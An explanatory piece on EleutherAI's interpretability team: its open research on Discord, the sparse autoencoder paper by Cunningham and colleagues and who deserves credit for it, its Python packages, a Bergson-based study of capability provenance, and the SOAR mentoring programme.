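CoreWeave was still donating GPUs when O'Brien and colleagues developed the filters for *Deep Ignorance*. They ran their attempts to break the safeguards on Isambard, a British supercomputer, and a fellowship in Cambridge gave O'Brien some financial support. Even so, cost was one reason they stopped training each model after 550 billion tokens, which left the models less capable than other open models of similar size. Computing costs also led Tigges and colleagues to leave the two largest Pythia models out of their search for circuits.

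## How does the team do research in public?

EleutherAI plans and discusses most of its research on its public Discord server, and interpretability projects have their own channels there. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) explained the method in *EleutherAI*, a paper about what they call "science in the open". Researchers who practise ordinary open science publish their data and code when they finish. At EleutherAI, anyone could also watch a project while it was going on, and join it. A typical project went like this:

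1. Someone had an idea, often from a newly published paper or a question left over from an earlier project.
2. That person usually ran the first experiments alone.
3. If others became interested, the person recruited volunteers and, once the plan was clear, asked for time on EleutherAI's shared GPUs.
4. The project might then get its own channel, where its members posted updates and passers-by offered advice.
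5. The group announced the finished work to the whole server and released what it had made.

Nobody had to apply for membership. Almost all discussion was in writing, so people in different time zones could take part and newcomers could read back through a project's history. Phang and colleagues thought the informal tone also made researchers more willing to mention half-tested guesses and failed experiments, which rarely get into papers. Other open groups worked less publicly at the time. LAION had a public server but did much of its research on a private one, and BigScience, which built the BLOOM model, used an invitation-only Slack.

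EleutherAI now has paid staff, but it still says its server "does not strongly differentiate between employees, volunteers, and collaborators at other institutions". It has become more cautious about beginners. In 2022, Phang and colleagues described people with no research experience leading projects within weeks, but EleutherAI now asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly observe.

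### How a volunteer project became an EleutherAI paper

One of the best-known interpretability papers with EleutherAI's name on it began with work at Conjecture, Leahy and Black's company. Researchers there made artificial activations out of known features and showed that a simple SAE could recover them. Their code was proprietary. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs wrote their own version, put it on GitHub and extended the experiment to a tiny language model. They reported their progress on a public forum and asked for a few thousand dollars to test how interpretable the features were. They also invited readers to join a thread that Cunningham had opened in June 2023 on EleutherAI's server, in a channel for community research projects.

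The paper came out that September. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. If x stands for the model's activations, c for the latents and x̂ for the copy of the activations that the SAE builds from them, training makes this quantity small:

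$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$$

The first term measures the error in the copy. The second adds up how active the latents are, which pushes the SAE to use only a few at a time, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The latents were on average more interpretable than single units of the model or the results of older mathematical methods, as measured by how well GPT-3.5 could predict their activity from GPT-4's descriptions. This advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. One latent was active on apostrophes, and switching it off mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next.

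The copies were far from perfect. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's copy at one layer of the smaller model raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 25 to 40. Cunningham and colleagues also saw some evidence that there was no single correct way to break up the activations, which Paulo and Belrose later tested directly.

### Whose paper was it?

When Biderman mentioned this paper in a forum discussion of EleutherAI's work, a reader was surprised that she counted it as EleutherAI's. The reader thought people at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had done most of it. EleutherAI's credit was for computing power, much like OpenAI's credit for access to its models.

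Biderman replied that the work had moved to EleutherAI's server in June and that three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation. EleutherAI offers this option to volunteers on any project it organises with them.

The author list supports Biderman's account of who did the work. Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Riggs contributed equally and all listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, though Cunningham and Ewart also listed others. Only Lee Sharkey listed Apollo. But Sharkey had also worked on the Conjecture experiments, so the reader was right that much of the idea came from outside EleutherAI.

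Most of the known funding also came from outside EleutherAI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had turned down EleutherAI's own application, supported Riggs. Open Philanthropy supported the fifth author, Robert Huben, and the MATS training programme helped Cunningham. EleutherAI supplied GPUs donated by CoreWeave, and a training run took less than an hour on one of them. Belrose discussed the experimental design with the authors and Biderman commented on drafts, but neither was an author.

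*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* can reasonably be called an EleutherAI community project, but not a product of Belrose's team. EleutherAI lists it among its own papers and says its research has led to more than 200 papers in all, though that total shouldn't be read as the output of 15 employees. Counting papers by first author wouldn't settle whose work they are. Huben is the first author of this paper's version in the proceedings of ICLR, a machine learning conference (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), but gave no affiliation on the earlier version.

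The paper also brought in more people. Biderman wrote that EleutherAI had since opened a channel for follow-up work, and that she believed Cunningham had two more paper ideas with over half a dozen people working on them.

### The team's software

The team releases much of its work as software. PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages, has six from the team:

| Package | What it is for |
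|---|---|
| elk | Training probes to find out what a model knows from its activations |
| concept-erasure | Removing a concept from activations, using LEACE and related methods |
| tokengrams | Counting short sequences of tokens in very large collections of text |
| sparsify | Training SAEs and transcoders |
| delphi | Having language models write descriptions of latents and score them |
| bergson | Estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour |

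A researcher can train an SAE with sparsify and describe its latents with delphi. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* gives a one-line command for training SAEs on a Pythia model. Sparsify also works with models from other developers, such as Llama 3 8B.

Research code often changes after a paper comes out, which can make the paper's results hard to reproduce. According to EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the team keeps a separate copy of delphi with the scripts for its paper on describing millions of latents, while it continues to change the main version. Quirke and colleagues provide settings files for repeating experiments from various papers with Bergson. They released Bergson 2.4.0 on 21 October 2026, four months after their paper. Its licence allows anyone to use and modify the code.

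People outside the team also find problems. One user wrote on a forum about latents that never activated, and someone working with the packages suggested training settings in sparsify that produce fewer of them. The same person thought delphi had been leaving these latents out without notice, and pointed to a proposed change that would report them.

### An outside study that used Bergson

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) is the clearest recent example of other researchers using Bergson. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues used it to find out which kinds of training text help OLMo3-7B, a model with openly available training data, to reason about social situations. The researchers came from Georgia Tech, EleutherAI, MATS and the Korean university KAIST. They first posted the paper in June 2026 and published it at COLM, a conference on language models.

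They sorted the training documents into 576 groups by topic and format, sampled 5.68 million documents, and estimated how much each group helped or hurt the model on four multiple-choice tests. The tests covered social reasoning, science reasoning, science knowledge and social science knowledge. The groups that mattered for social reasoning were very different from those that mattered for the other three tests. The estimates for social reasoning had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those for any other test, while the estimates for the other three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The most helpful group for social reasoning was customer-support text about literature.

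To test these estimates, Matlin and colleagues trained the model to forget text from the groups with high estimated influence, and compared this with forgetting random text on the same topics. Accuracy on the social reasoning test typically fell by 1.6 percentage points more when they targeted the influential text. On the other tests the difference was small or, in one case, reversed. The method found text that matters for social reasoning, but the evidence that it works for other abilities is weak.

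The study had to average scores over groups because the scores for single documents were too noisy. It used TrackStar, one of Bergson's less accurate methods. In a comparison published with the software, Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2 without the 1% of examples that a version of TrackStar ranked highest. This did slightly less damage than removing the examples that an ordinary keyword search ranked highest, although the margins of error overlap.

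Three of the study's 11 authors, Jaburi, Quirke and Biderman, had also written the Bergson paper, so the study isn't fully independent evidence of demand for Bergson. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used LEACE, which is better evidence of outside interest in the team's work. The social reasoning study also took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU. Most volunteers couldn't afford research on that scale, even with free software.

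### Summer of Open AI Research

EleutherAI has also tried to make it easier for beginners to join projects. In its Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR), people with little research experience spend five weeks on a project with a mentor, entirely online. The idea came from a conversation in the server's off-topic channel about newcomers who wanted to help but had no obvious way to start.

The first SOAR, in August 2025, had no budget. EleutherAI expected about 100 applications and got more than 500. It accepted 142 people for 12 projects, and 99 were still active at the end. Workshops later accepted at least four papers from the programme, which were the first publications for most of the participants involved. One participant, who had worked on automated interpretability, went on to a MATS fellowship and thought SOAR had been the deciding factor.

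In 2026 Gonçalo Paulo was a mentor on four projects, one of them jointly with Elena Golimblevskaia of the Fraunhofer HHI research institute in Germany. Their joint project was to test whether certain SAEs really arrange a model's features into a hierarchy, from general to specific. The other three were:

- repeating the work on SAEs trained from different random starting points, and finding out why a later study got different results
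- reproducing Anthropic's experiments with a method that describes activations in ordinary language, and testing whether editing the descriptions changes what a model does
- testing whether the order of a model's training data affects "subliminal learning", in which one model passes on a preference, such as a favourite animal, to another through lists of numbers

In the first of these, Paulo asked newcomers to re-examine one of the team's main results and planned to have them publish a blog post about their work. The project description doesn't specify how the later study's results differed, so it isn't yet clear whether the original finding needs correcting. The three 2026 papers that EleutherAI lists so far came from other mentors' projects.

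### Benefits and costs

Some researchers are drawn to EleutherAI mainly by what it releases. EleutherAI's *Naomi Saphra* is an interview with a Harvard research fellow who studies how language models memorise text. Saphra contributes because EleutherAI publishes the training text, the checkpoints and even the internal state of the training algorithm. Saphra calls it the only organisation to release this much detail. Another volunteer, Mohammad Aflah Khan, told EleutherAI that he found the server through a tweet announcing Pythia and then joined other projects. In her statement to the Senate forum, Biderman warned about growing "secrecy and privatization" in AI research.

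Phang and colleagues acknowledged that working in public had drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest or delivered work late. Other groups could take an idea from the server and publish it first without giving credit, and companies had the resources to do so quickly. EleutherAI sometimes cited its own tweets to show that it had been first, but it accepted this risk as part of working in public. With SAEs, working in public may have helped. When Anthropic published its own study of the technique, it acknowledged the paper by Cunningham and colleagues and the interim reports that led up to it.

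Some information could also be dangerous to share. Phang and colleagues admitted that EleutherAI couldn't check every conversation as carefully as its major releases, and relied on members to be responsible. The team does withhold some material. For example, after using Bergson to find the training text that taught a model about biosecurity, Quirke and colleagues published the method and results but not the final model or data from that experiment.

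Maintenance is also a problem, because the team's three current members look after six packages alongside their research. Users can ask for help with Bergson in a Discord channel or by e-mailing Quirke, who may no longer be on the team. If Quirke has left, support may depend on the other developers or on volunteers.

Working in public also doesn't give the team access to the parameters of the strongest models. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, which nobody outside the company could have done without its help. The team can try the same methods on open models but can't check whether the results hold for closed ones. Even Paulo's project on Anthropic's method was possible only because Anthropic had released models for it.
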